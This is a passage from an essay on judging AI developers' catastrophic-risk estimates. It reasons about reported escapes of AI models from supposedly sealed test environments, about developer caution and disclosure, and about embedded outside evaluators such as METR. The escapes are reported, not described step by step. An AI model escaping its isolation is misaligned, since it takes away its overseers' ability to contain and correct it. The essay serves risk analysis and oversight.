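One escape disproves the claim that a test environment is sealed, but not the claim that such environments rarely leak. If a company ran 5,000 tests and three of them leaked, it would have contained 99.94% of them. The three leaks might also share a cause, such as one wrong setting, as the three meltdowns at Fukushima did.

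A few escapes also do not refute a low estimate of catastrophic risk. Escapes may be somewhat more common at companies where a catastrophe is more likely, which would make them some evidence of a higher risk. Suppose an escape has a 90% chance of happening in a year at a company with a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100, and a 50% chance at one with a risk of 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who thought there was a 10% chance that a company's risk was 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000 should raise that chance to about 17% after an escape.

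The incidents matter more for the argument behind an estimate. A developer that expects a model to escape once in 1,000 years, and thinks that one escape in ten would lead to a catastrophe, would put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. If escapes turn out to happen every five years, the same reasoning gives 1 in 50.

The developer can keep its original figure only if it now believes that just one escape in 2,000 would be catastrophic. It could be right, since none of the known escapes was a catastrophe, but even four harmless escapes are too few to rule out a catastrophe rate of 50% per escape with 95% confidence. When a safeguard fails and the developer's rating stays the same, a reviewer can ask which other assumption the developer has made more optimistic and what evidence supports the change.

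The escapes are examples of an illusion of control as defined earlier, because the companies wrongly believed that they had isolated their models. But they don't show whether this belief lowered anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk. To find out, researchers would need estimates that staff made before the incidents, preferably alongside estimates from colleagues who had doubted that the models were isolated.

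### Evidence of caution

Developers have also rated risks higher than the evidence required. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution. It later slowed the release of a more capable model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. This approach treats a model as risky until there is evidence that it is safe, as a safety case should. Delaying a product usually hurts the company, but a high rating doesn't always, because it can also advertise what the model can do.

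Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release its more capable Model 2. It also said it was less confident in its assessment than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. An organisation that wrongly believed it had complete control would be unlikely to volunteer this.

Some people at these companies publicly describe AI as very dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. Researchers who left the company have warned about threats to human existence, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report.

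These warnings show that the developers' staff aren't generally optimistic about AI, but they don't show that the companies' ratings are accurate. Someone could think, without contradiction, that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years and a 1 in 10,000 chance that today's model will cause one this year, if they expect most of the danger to come from later models. Someone who thinks the danger comes mainly from other companies' models is comparing them with their own company's models, and that comparison may or may not be right.

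Voluntary disclosure is evidence that a company is not deliberately understating its problems, at least the ones it discloses. Judging companies by the number of problems they disclose would discourage disclosure. A company that finds and publishes four of its five incidents would look worse than a company that has ten and finds only one.

### Reviewers inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could reduce dependence on documents that the developers choose to share. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, Tom's Guide reports. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture therefore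 has more access than most outside reviewers but is less financially independent than the auditors under Gujarat's new rules.

METR, by contrast, relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. Anthropic could veto METR's May review, but it has given up that right for the new assessments and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

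Anthropic compares this to placing permanent inspectors in large banks. But bank inspectors work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, whereas METR's main power is to publish what it finds. Anthropic also chose METR, and can presumably choose someone else in future.

Outside evaluators learn less from access to a developer's building and documents if its employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators may hear least from the employees who are most worried about a system, and a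 risk estimate based on interviews would then be too low even if every interviewee was honest.
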